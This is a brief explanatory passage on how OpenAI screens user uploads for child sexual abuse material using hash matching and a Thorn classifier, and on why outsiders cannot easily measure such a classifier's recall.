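Companies can also look for abuse material in what their users upload. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes two tools. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, including a library that Thorn has checked. Since a newly generated picture is not in such a library, OpenAI also runs a Thorn classifier on uploads to find uncatalogued material. OpenAI's child-safety team reports the cases it finds.

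Outsiders have difficulty evaluating a classifier of this kind. They can use adult and harmless pictures to measure how often it raises false alarms, but only an organisation with legal access to labelled abuse images can measure its recall, the share of those images it detects. Adult pornography cannot replace them in a recall test because the classifier has to tell the two apart.
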